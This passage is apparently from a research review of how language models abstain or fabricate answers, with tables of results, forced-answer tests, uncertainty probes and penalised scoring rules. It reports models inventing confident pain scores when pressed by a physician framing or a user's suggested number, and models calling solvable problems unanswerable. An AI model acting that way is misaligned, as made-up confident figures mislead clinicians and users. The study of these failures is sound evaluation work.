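The researchers then took one neutral transcript from each participant and pressed the models for a number. In the first framing, a physician needed a rating immediately and refusing was not an option. In the second, the patient was in significant pain, according to the intake notes. In the third, the user suggested a score of about 8. Each framing had three wordings. De and Pavuluri counted a score as a confident fabrication if the model reported at least 0.7 confidence in it.

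| Model | Abstained, physician framing (range over three wordings) | Confident fabrication, physician framing | Confident fabrication, user suggests a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 (0.92–1.00) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.96 (0.90–1.00) | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 (0.29–1.00) | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 (0.14–0.92) | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 (0.18–1.00) | 0.01 | 0.00 |
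| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 (0.29–0.45) | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 (0.00–0.45) | 0.76 | 0.99 |

Gemini abstained on every neutral transcript when the prompt was cooperative, but it confidently made up a score in more than half of the trials with the physician framing. In one such case, a model reported a pain score of 10 with a confidence of 1.0 based on the words "10 inches".

GPT-5.2 also stopped abstaining in 43% of those trials, but its average confidence when it answered was only 0.27. Giving a number with low confidence is a reasonable response to a demand for a best estimate. GPT-5.2 would look similar to GPT-4o mini if we counted only abstentions, but GPT-4o mini was much more likely to present its number as reliable.

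Which models fabricate confidently depends on the kind of pressure. De and Pavuluri's conclusion that confident fabrication is specific to Gemini and Llama holds for the physician framing, but when the user suggested a score, GPT-4o mini fabricated confidently four times as often as Gemini.

### How far "provably" holds

The classifier's score of 0.49 doesn't by itself justify De and Pavuluri's description of the transcripts as provably uninformative. It shows that one simple method, which ignored word order and any word found in fewer than five recordings, did no better than chance with 51 speakers. A better method might find something. For example, a person in pain might misread a word or stop mid-sentence, and the transcript could preserve that.

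The random order of the sentences is a better argument, because it rules out any link between the chosen text and the pain. Only mistakes in the reading or transcription could still carry information, and the transcripts were mostly accurate, with an average word error rate of 7.8% and a median of zero. The result for sound supports this argument by showing that the pain labels are not just noise. Pure noise in the labels would have produced the transcript score of 0.49 even if the words had been informative. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may have detected the effect of cold water on the voice instead of pain, but this doesn't affect the case against the transcripts.

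The pressure prompts are a bigger problem because they can supply information that the transcript lacks. Two of the three framings include a statement that the patient is in pain, and a model that answers 8 after the user suggests 8 has some support for its answer, although the instructions limited it to the transcript. The physician framing includes no claim about how much pain the patient feels, so the rates of 0.53 and 0.76 are better evidence of fabrication than Llama's 0.99.

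### Taking away the option to stall

De and Pavuluri made sure that the model lacked the answer. The opposite approach, a forced-answer test, is to take a question on which the model stalled, forbid stalling, and see whether the model answers correctly.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* tests three models on two sets of logic problems, FLD and FOLIO. Each problem gives some facts and a conclusion, which is either true or false. When the prompt also offered "Unknown", the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems. When the researchers asked those problems again without that option, the models answered 66.1% of them correctly.

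Some of these right answers must be luck, since a coin toss would get half of the problems right. Let α be the share of stalls on which the model could in fact find the answer, and suppose that it always answers those correctly. On the remaining share, 1 − α, suppose that it guesses and is right half the time. The share of right answers, P, is then

P = α + (1 − α)/2 = (1 + α)/2

so that

α = 2P − 1

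With P = 66.1%, α is 32.2%, which means the model could find the answer in about 32 of every 100 stalls. It guessed on the other 68 and got 34 of them right, for a total of 66 correct answers. Across models and problem sets, P ranged from 52.5%, for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, to 83.4%, which puts α between 5% and 67%.

The paper calls 32% a strict lower bound, but that holds only if guesses are right at most half the time. If a guess is right with probability g, the formula becomes α = (P − g)/(1 − g).

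| Chance that a guess is right | Estimated share of stalls that hid an answer |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 44% |
| 0.50 | 32% |
| 0.60 | 15% |
| 0.66 | almost none |

Both problem sets contain equal numbers of true and false conclusions, but the problems on which the models stalled may be unbalanced. If most of those conclusions are false, a model that answers "false" whenever it can't find a proof will be right on them more than half the time.

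One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. The premises state that Jack is either a human or a phone, and they imply that he is human. The model had to judge whether Jack is an iPhone. It reasoned that the premises don't require this and answered "Uncertain". Without that option, it answered "False", which the answer key marks as correct. "False" follows only if "either … or" means that Jack can't be both. The model never drew that conclusion in its reasoning, so its second answer may have been just the nearest available label for "not proven".

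Besides removing an option, the second prompt told the model to pay more attention and that the problem could be solved by reasoning. A model that had stalled because the problem seemed to have no answer now had assurance that it did, and another chance to find it. The result therefore measures what a model can do with encouragement and a second attempt, which may be more than it could do the first time. The models also ran on a partner company's servers, and the researchers warn that their performance may be very different from that of the public versions.

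The test still shows that these stalls are a poor guide to what the models can do, even when they repeat. The models chose "Unknown" on all three further attempts for about two-thirds of the problems on which they had stalled. When the researchers asked whether each problem was too difficult for the model or unanswerable, the models chose unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases. That was false, because every one of these problems had a definite answer, whether or not the model could have found it. But the models did not stall at random, since they chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time on problems where it was the correct answer.

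### Lucky guesses

The formula estimates how many stalls occurred when the model knew the answer, but it doesn't identify which ones. In the example, 34 of the 66 right answers were guesses, so treating every right answer as proof of hidden knowledge would be wrong about half the time.

More options make lucky guesses rarer. With k options and even guessing, the formula becomes α = (kP − 1)/(k − 1). The Arctic questions had four possible answers, and Terra answered about 52% of them correctly, which gives α = (4 × 0.52 − 1)/3, or about 36%. Astra answered about 34% correctly and abstained on most of the others. The two models may therefore know a similar number of the findings, with Terra guessing where Astra abstains. If so, Astra did not know the answer in most of the abstentions that Wilcox and colleagues count as false. Only a forced-answer test on Astra could confirm this, since the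 two models may know different things.

Some of Astra's right answers may have come from choosing the most plausible option on the list rather than from knowing the finding. When the researchers replaced the right option with a wrong one, Astra still chose an answer in 26% of its responses. A model that knew the finding should have noticed that it was missing.

Drawing more samples doesn't reliably expose a lucky guess, because a model can make the same guess every time. In another test, De and Pavuluri varied the patient's supposed ethnicity but kept the same neutral transcript. Whenever GPT-5.2 gave a score, the score was 1. Across all the recordings, 46.9% of the ratings are 1, so a model that always answered 1 would be right almost half the time without knowing anything about the speaker, and its answers would never vary. Ten replies of 1868 could likewise be one lucky guess about Tarrow,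 repeated ten times.

### Forcing answers to open questions

An open question has no list of options, so a guess is much less likely to be right. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, gave 16 models a forced-answer test on such questions. They first asked each model a set of short factual questions and let it refuse any of them. They then repeated the refused questions, told the model to always answer, and included ten worked examples that each gave an answer. They counted a second refusal as wrong.

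The two rounds show whether a model refuses the questions it would get wrong. Suppose it refuses 400 of 1,000 questions, gets 60 of those right when forced to answer, and gets 300 of the other 600 right. Its error rate is then 85% on the questions it refused and 50% on the ones it chose to answer, so its refusals contain some information about what it knows. If the two rates were equal, its refusals would be no more informative than random ones. The refusals also conceal 60 right answers.

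Pan and colleagues summarise this relationship as a rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. A value of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means there is no relation. Five open models averaged 0.48 on questions from Wikipedia. Prompts that asked for more caution changed how often models refused much more than they changed this correlation, so telling a model to be careful produces more refusals without making it much better at choosing which questions to refuse.

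A model can still answer an open question correctly by luck, and the probability of this is harder to calculate. If a model has learned only that Tarrow was building organs in the 1890s, 40 birth years might be plausible. If it is more likely to answer with years around 1868, its chance of being right is better than 1 in 40, but the researcher cannot tell how much better.

A wrong forced answer doesn't prove ignorance either. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases where a model's internal states ranked the correct answer perfectly, although the model practically never gave it in 1,000 samples. Rewording the question may also bring out an answer that the first prompt missed, as in Kim and colleagues' re-elicitation test, so "not known" means only that the model didn't show the knowledge under the prompts tried so far.

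### Four ways to fix answerability

Because it is hard to find out what a model knows, many researchers choose questions whose answers it can't know. The table shows how four common methods would work for a question like the one about Tarrow.

| Method | Example | Why the model should lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | Ask when an organ builder who never existed was born | No true answer exists |
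| Event after the training cutoff | Ask who restored a church organ last month | The training text is older than the event |
| Withheld document | Remove the birth year from a biography in the prompt | The text no longer contains it |
| Blocked tool | Have the parish database return an unreadable value | The only source has failed |

Asking about an invented person rules out lucky guesses, because no birth year can be right for someone who never lived. But there may turn out to be a real Edmund Tarrow, which would make some answers defensible. The best reply about an invented organ builder is also "I can find no record of such a person", rather than the "I don't know his birth year" that suits a real but obscure one. A model that learns to spot unlikely names could therefore do well on questions about invented people and still fabricate answers about obscure real ones. Once someone publishes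 the questions, later models may also learn from discussions of them that the person is fictional.

Questions about events after a model's training cutoff have real answers, so a grader can check the responses against them. But the cutoff date is often uncertain, and developers may add newer material in post-training. A model could also predict some events from earlier information, such as the winner of an election from polls, or the restorer of an organ from a contract signed a year before. If the question is about something that changes, such as who holds an office, the model may name the previous holder, which is an outdated answer it learned rather than a fabrication. These tests also expire, because the next model's training text may include the event.

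Withholding a document doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Without van Buuren's passages, gpt-4o-mini still answered some of the questions consistently and correctly. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that larger, leading models answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time when the documents they were given were insufficient. The paper calls a document sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

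Those right answers were not all memorised. Joren and colleagues report that many remained after they excluded the questions a model could answer without any documents. An incomplete document can supply part of the answer while the model recalls the rest from training, or it can narrow the possibilities enough for the model to guess correctly. A grader who treats every answer given without sufficient documents as a fabrication would be wrong about some of these cases.

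Careful editing can remove more of the clues. *RefusalBench* (2025) includes a passage that states only that a company called Apex acquired another company, followed by a question about which one. A model might have learned the answer in training if the takeover were real, but not if Apex is fictional.

A model that has memorised a mathematics problem could supply a number removed from it, even though the number is arbitrary. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* counts a question as answerable only if its text determines exactly one answer, but some of its problems are altered versions of well-known test questions that a model may have memorised. The study also shows that models can notice missing information without abstaining. On questions with missing information, two reasoning models recognised the problem in their written reasoning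 in 45.3% and 52.9% of cases, but abstained in only 18.6% and 21.1%.

Blocking a tool gives more control over what the model could have known when the fact is private as well as fictional. The requests in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* concern fictional internal systems, whose records should not appear in any training text, so the model had no other source when the lookup failed. This method can still go wrong if the value appears elsewhere in the conversation or if the tool returns partly useful information. For example, an out-of-date balance is some evidence about the current one, and a model that reports it with its date has not invented anything.

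Like the tool-failure test, each of these methods needs matching questions that the model can answer. For De and Pavuluri, the spoken pain ratings served this purpose. For Tarrow, a researcher could write a fictional biography and ask the model for his birth year ten times with the year in the text and ten times without it. If the text omitted the year, any year the model gave would be unsupported, even if it gave the same one every time. The model would be making a false claim if it said it didn't know the year when the text included it, regardless of how much the wording varied between answers.

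## Evidence from other models and from internal states

Someone who asks a model for Tarrow's birth year usually has no baptismal record to check the reply against. If ten samples all give 1871, more samples from the same model add little evidence. Two other sources of evidence are the replies of different models and the numbers a model computes while producing a reply. Neither requires a reference answer when the user asks the question, but some methods need reference answers beforehand to train a detector.

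### Asking a different model

If only one model has a strong preference for 1871, other models will probably give other years. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this idea into a score. With s as the similarity in meaning between two replies, they compute three quantities for a model:

AU = 1 − average s among the model's own replies

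TU = 1 − average s between the model's replies and those of other models

EU = TU − AU

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) in the paper measures how much the model's own samples disagree, whether or not the question allows several answers, so it is not really aleatoric. The paper presents total uncertainty (TU) as the sum of AU and epistemic uncertainty (EU), but AU cancels out of that sum, leaving the model's average disagreement with the other models.

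Suppose each of five models gives a single birth year for Tarrow every time it is asked. Two give 1871, and the others give 1849, 1862 and 1868. If s is 1 for matching years and 0 otherwise, AU is zero for all five. A model that gives 1871 matches one of the other four, so its TU is 0.75. The model that gives 1868, the only correct one, matches none, so its TU is 1. TU exposes errors that resampling would miss, but it gives the correct model a worse score than the two that give 1871.

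Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. They compared two replies from each model with ten replies from one model, so both methods used ten samples. TU had a higher average AUROC than AU on every task, with the largest gain (0.15) on HotpotQA. Among the 5% of answers on which a model's own samples agreed most, wrong answers had higher EU than right ones, so comparing different models helps identify errors that a model repeats consistently.

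On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The practical gains were often small. On HotpotQA, for example, when the researchers withheld the most suspect 20% of answers, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with TU and 66.2% with AU.

EU worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. Where they got different questions right, the models also disagreed with right answers, as they do with 1868 in the example. EU also worked less well on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as summarisation.

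Hamidieh says in MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that using models from different companies worked better than more complex approaches. According to the paper, the method can underestimate uncertainty if the models have similar training data.

### Reading an answer with a second model

A second model can also help without writing an answer of its own. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers. *Too Consistent to Detect* combines probes on two models:

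1. The first model answers the question.
2. The second model, called the verifier, processes the question together with that answer. The researchers record its hidden state at the last token.
3. A probe trained on answers marked right or wrong converts this state into an error score, s_V. Another probe does the same with the first model's hidden state, giving s_M.
4. The final score is (1 − λ)s_M + λs_V. The researchers choose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, that works best on a separate set of marked answers.

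The idea came from a comparison of two models' self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. Llama is five times as large, so it probably got many of the others right.

The table shows AUROC on repeated errors in SciQ before and after adding the verifier. The last column is for probes trained only on TriviaQA.

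| Model that answered | Probes trained on SciQ | Probes trained on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 → 0.87 | 0.73 → 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.75 → 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.75 → 0.81 | 0.74 → 0.79 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.85 |

The verifier also helped on TriviaQA, by 0.03 to 0.10.

The researchers attribute the gain to models making different errors, but their comparison of verifiers suggests that the verifier's knowledge matters at least as much. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 by itself, and adding Qwen's own hidden states raised this only to 0.879. Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.869 as the verifier even though it comes from the same family as the smaller model, and the best weight was λ = 1, which ignores the smaller model's states. A user with access to such a model might do better asking it the question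 directly.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If two models were trained on much the same text, their agreement may reflect a shared error. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Imagination*, tested this with questions that have no true answer. They asked 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts and to mark one of the four options as correct. One question asks which two particles are involved in the "Peterson interaction", which doesn't exist. The other models then answered each question, seeing only its text and the four options.

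When they gave an answer, models chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For some questions, the first model had written a paragraph about the invented concept beforehand. On these questions, the answering models chose the marked option 86% of the time, although they never saw the paragraph.

Some of this agreement comes from clues in the questions. In those based on a paragraph, the marked option was often the longest. When the researchers guessed the answers to 340 questions, they chose the marked option for 35% of the direct questions and 55% of those based on a paragraph. The models agreed with one another far more often than that, although none of them could have known the answers. Two models can therefore agree on a fabrication as readily as on a fact.

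Models also share errors on real questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Ding found six questions, out of 46 from GPQA, that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got wrong, but treats this comparison as exploratory because it is so small.

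The 87% and the 9.6% measure different things. Suppose one model repeats an error on each of 100 questions. A second model gets 90 of these right and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 9 of the other 10. The second model shares only 9% of the first model's errors, but the two agree on 90% of the questions they both get wrong. The 87% also comes from multiple-choice questions, where there are few wrong answers to choose from.

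*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These figures are weaker evidence about factual questions, because every sensible forecaster will be wrong in the same direction if an unlikely event happens. The human range also comes from a different study.

### More different or more accurate?

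How much does it help to choose a checker whose errors differ from the first model's? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The table applies the formula to invented cases.

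| First model accepts | Second model accepts | Correlation of errors | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

The two correlations are real averages from the study, which covered 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. For one type of probe on the models' hidden states, the correlation averaged 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Both probes accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. For another type of probe, the correlation also fell across families, but the share of false claims accepted by both rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In these tests, choosing a checker from another family did little to reduce shared errors. In the invented example, halving the checker's error rate helps more than making its errors less correlated.

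Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to prove that some shared errors exist without any reference answers. They ask both models about two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "Tarrow was born before 1870" and "Tarrow was born in 1870 or later". If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made an error in common. On three of the study's question collections, between 8 and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and this check could prove an error in 2 to 11%. (These are medians over pairs of models, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes.)

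The check would miss two models that consistently place Tarrow's birth in 1871. Both would reject the first claim and accept the second, so neither would contradict itself. The check therefore finds the fewest contradictions in models trained to be consistent.

### Predicting disagreement from a single pass

Drawing ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as drawing one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid most of this extra computation by predicting the disagreement from one hidden state. For each training question, they record the model's hidden state, draw ten samples at temperature 1 and compute the semantic entropy of the samples. They label the entropy high or low and train a logistic regression to predict that label from the hidden state. On a new question, the probe predicts the label from the hidden state of a single reply, or even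 of the prompt before the model has written anything.

The probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and task. When the researchers added passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although the researchers had never trained it on questions with passages.

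The researchers compared the entropy probes with probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct. On the training tasks, the two types detected wrong answers about equally well. On new tasks, the entropy probes did better by 8 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) for short answers and 2 to 6 points for sentence-length ones. They still did worse than drawing the ten samples.

An entropy probe doesn't need reference answers, but its training labels don't distinguish repeated errors from repeated right answers. Ten replies of 1871 get the label "low", as do ten replies of 1868, so a probe that learned these labels perfectly would give both sets a low score. An imperfect probe might still give some repeated errors a high score, for example if their hidden states resemble those behind scattered guesses, but its training doesn't reward this.

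A correctness probe gets different labels for 1868 and 1871, so it can learn to separate them. Training it requires a set of answers marked against reference answers, and the probe may not work as well on other subjects. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the type of data it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new collections. Using both models' hidden states gave no advantage over using those of the better model alone.

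A correctness probe may also learn to recognise hard questions without detecting what the model knows. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, checked this by comparing probes with classifiers given only features of the question, such as its words, subject and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, on Kazei's own set of questions, the probe's accuracy was only 2.4 percentage points higher than the classifier's, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, on questions about entities of varying popularity, it was about 25 points higher. Without this comparison, a probe's high score is therefore little evidence that it detects what the model knows.

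### Uncertainty left in the probabilities

A model can repeat an answer and still give some probability to alternatives. For example, it might give its most likely token a probability of 0.95. The entropy is then 0.20 nats if one other token has the remaining 0.05, and 0.39 nats if 50 tokens share it equally. Ten samples often include none of these alternatives. At temperature 0.7, the probability of a single alternative falls from 0.05 to about 0.015, so it has about a 14% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples.

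Huang and colleagues tested whether this remaining uncertainty identifies confident errors. They took 500 wrong and 500 right answers from each of two post-trained models and computed the entropy of the token probabilities at the final layer. Every answer had an average token probability of at least 0.95.

| Signal | AUROC, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
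| Average token probability of the answer | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Final-layer entropy | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Final-layer entropy did much better than agreement, but only slightly better than average token probability, which is simpler to compute. Among all high-confidence answers, withholding the 20% with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen. Withholding the 20% with the lowest average probability gave the same results. More than a fifth of the remaining answers were still wrong for both models.

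When a model writes out its reasoning, useful signs of uncertainty may appear early. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, trained classifiers to predict wrong answers from token probabilities in the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of a single solution. For some combinations of model and test, an early part of the reasoning predicted failure better than the full reasoning. The researchers infer that the model had settled on a wrong approach, which it would probably repeat in other samples. For other combinations, the full reasoning was the most informative. These patterns describe a model's behaviour across a whole test and don't identify the kind of failure on a particular question. Training the classifiers also required solutions marked right or wrong.

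### Do these signals separate honest stalls from fabrications?

Disagreement between models doesn't distinguish a model that admits it has no answer from models that invent one. Suppose one model truthfully replies that it has no date for Tarrow, while four others invent four different years. Every model disagrees with all the rest, so all five can have a TU of 1. It would help to first separate stalls, which are replies that give no date, from answers. If four models stalled and the fifth gave a year, the stalls would be a reason to doubt that year. They wouldn't prove it wrong, since the fifth model might be the only one that learned it.

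Hidden states show whether a model is about to refuse a question. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, of which it refused 147 and answered 402 wrongly. A probe on the hidden state before the first token separated the refusals from the wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944. But nearly all the refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the tokens most strongly associated with the probe were forms of the word "as", so the probe seems to have detected how the reply would begin rather than the model's lack of knowledge. The model also refused only questions about events after its training cutoff, and answered obscure older questions wrongly instead of refusing them.

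Kazei then changed the hidden state to make a refusal more or less likely. Strong pushes towards refusal made all 30 wrong answers begin with refusal words, but only about a third became actual refusals. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its hidden state, had the same effect. A push away from refusal turned 77% of 30 refusals into wrong answers and left 17% as refusals, so only about two became right answers. This works like a forced-answer test, and it suggests that the model couldn't have answered most of these questions correctly. But nobody had verified the reference answers for most of the questions about recent events.

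Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, come closer to measuring whether a stall is justified. Before the model writes anything, they take the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtract the score of the most likely token that would begin a stall. A positive difference indicates that the model will answer, and the sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Across ten models and three question collections, the difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models' scores contained some information about answerability that their replies didn't reflect.

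The researchers then trained a classifier on the parts of each model that most affected this choice, using questions labelled answerable or unanswerable. It chose correctly between answering and stalling 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores did, and it stalled on answerable questions 2.5 times less often. Such a classifier could flag possible fabrications, where a model answers a question that appears unanswerable, and possibly false stalls, where it stalls on one that appears answerable.

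Its labels, however, describe the question and the text supplied with it, not what each model learned. The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with passages that lacked the necessary information. A classifier trained on these labels might recognise that a biography in the prompt omits Tarrow's birth year but not that the model never learned it. To test this, researchers would need questions for which they already know whether the model learned the answer.

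## Scoring a model on answers, stalls and fabrications together

After a grader labels a model's replies, the points chosen for each label determine whether the model gains by guessing.

### Why accuracy rewards a guess

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, so a stall and a wrong answer both score zero. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a guessed date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, as Kalai and colleagues note in OpenAI's summary of their 2025 work. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance.

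The paper proves that a stall is never the best reply under this kind of grading, however unsure the model is. If the model assigns some answer any chance of being right, giving that answer has an expected score above zero, and a stall scores zero. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still scores higher on average than a stall whenever the search fails.

Kalai and colleagues also checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a stall could still score below a fabrication.

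They argue that guessing survives the later stages of training because developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores. The survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from it.

### What a wrong answer should cost

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a stall earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

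p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero, and so better than a stall, when p > L/(1 + L). Calling that threshold t and solving for L gives

L = t / (1 − t)

To make answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, a test should therefore deduct 0.75/0.25 = 3 points for a wrong answer. The last column below shows the expected score of an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence |
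|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the cost at t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

A test can create the same incentive by giving t points for a stall, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. More generally, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that any three rewards reduce to a single threshold, as long as a right answer earns more than a stall and a stall earns at least as much as a wrong answer:

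t = (stall − wrong) / (right − wrong)

Over a whole test, the score is the number of right answers minus L times the number of wrong ones. It is positive only if more than a fraction t of the answers the model commits to are right. A model that stalls on every question scores zero, so zero is a useful benchmark for other models.

The American SAT penalized wrong answers for years, and some Indian entrance exams have too. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) mainly proposes adding the scoring rule to each question in the prompt, so that the model can decide whether a guess is worthwhile, as a student does in an exam.

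### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA in September 2025. The first three rows below show the percentages it reported, and the other rows show the scores after applying the penalties.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Stalls | 52 | 1 |
| Score at t = 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Score at t = 0.5 | −4 | −51 |
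| Score at t = 0.75 | −56 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, has higher accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. At any threshold above about 4%, it scores lower than the newer model. At t = 0.75, both models score lower than one that always stalls.

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar pair of models again, with and without an instruction to always make a best guess. Without it, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and stalled on the rest. With it, the model got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong ones by 55.9, so about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers the model gave without the instruction. This forced-answer test showed that GPT-5-mini had mostly stalled on questions it would have got wrong.

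GPT-5-mini also became slightly more accurate than o4-mini, which got 20.2% right under the same instruction. GPT-5-mini was therefore less accurate in the first run because it stalled more often, not because it lacked knowledge that o4-mini had.

### Rewarding a check for disagreement

The same paper tests whether a scoring rule would encourage developers to use sample disagreement. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it stalls. The table shows the results with and without this check, with no scoring rule in the prompt. The share of wrong answers is calculated here from the published scores.

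| Model | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. But it raised every model's score when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1.

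About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok passed the check, as did two-thirds of Claude's. In these cases the model gave consistent wrong answers, or at least rated them as consistent. Claude was stalling on about a third of the questions before the check, so it may have already withheld many of its less stable guesses.

The table shows that the check improves scores under a penalty even when the prompt doesn't mention one, although Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a case for stating the penalty in the prompt. The benefit of stating it is that the same model can guess on a test that rewards guessing and stall on one that doesn't. All four models stalled more as the stated threshold rose, but without the check they all still scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

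### Penalised scores in 2026

Some public rankings now deduct points for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, without stating the penalty. The score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

which corresponds to t = 0.5. Partly correct answers and stalls count as zero. When the ranking launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always stalled would have come fourth. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. It got 36% of all the questions right and therefore about 31% wrong.

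Scores have since risen sharply, even though the new version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, removed questions that had become too easy. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led it with a score of 67. The model got 79% of the questions right, which, given its score, means it got about 12% wrong. With the same answers, it would score 43 at t = 0.75 but −29 at t = 0.9. At t = 0.9, it would have to withhold more of its doubtful answers to beat a model that always stalls.

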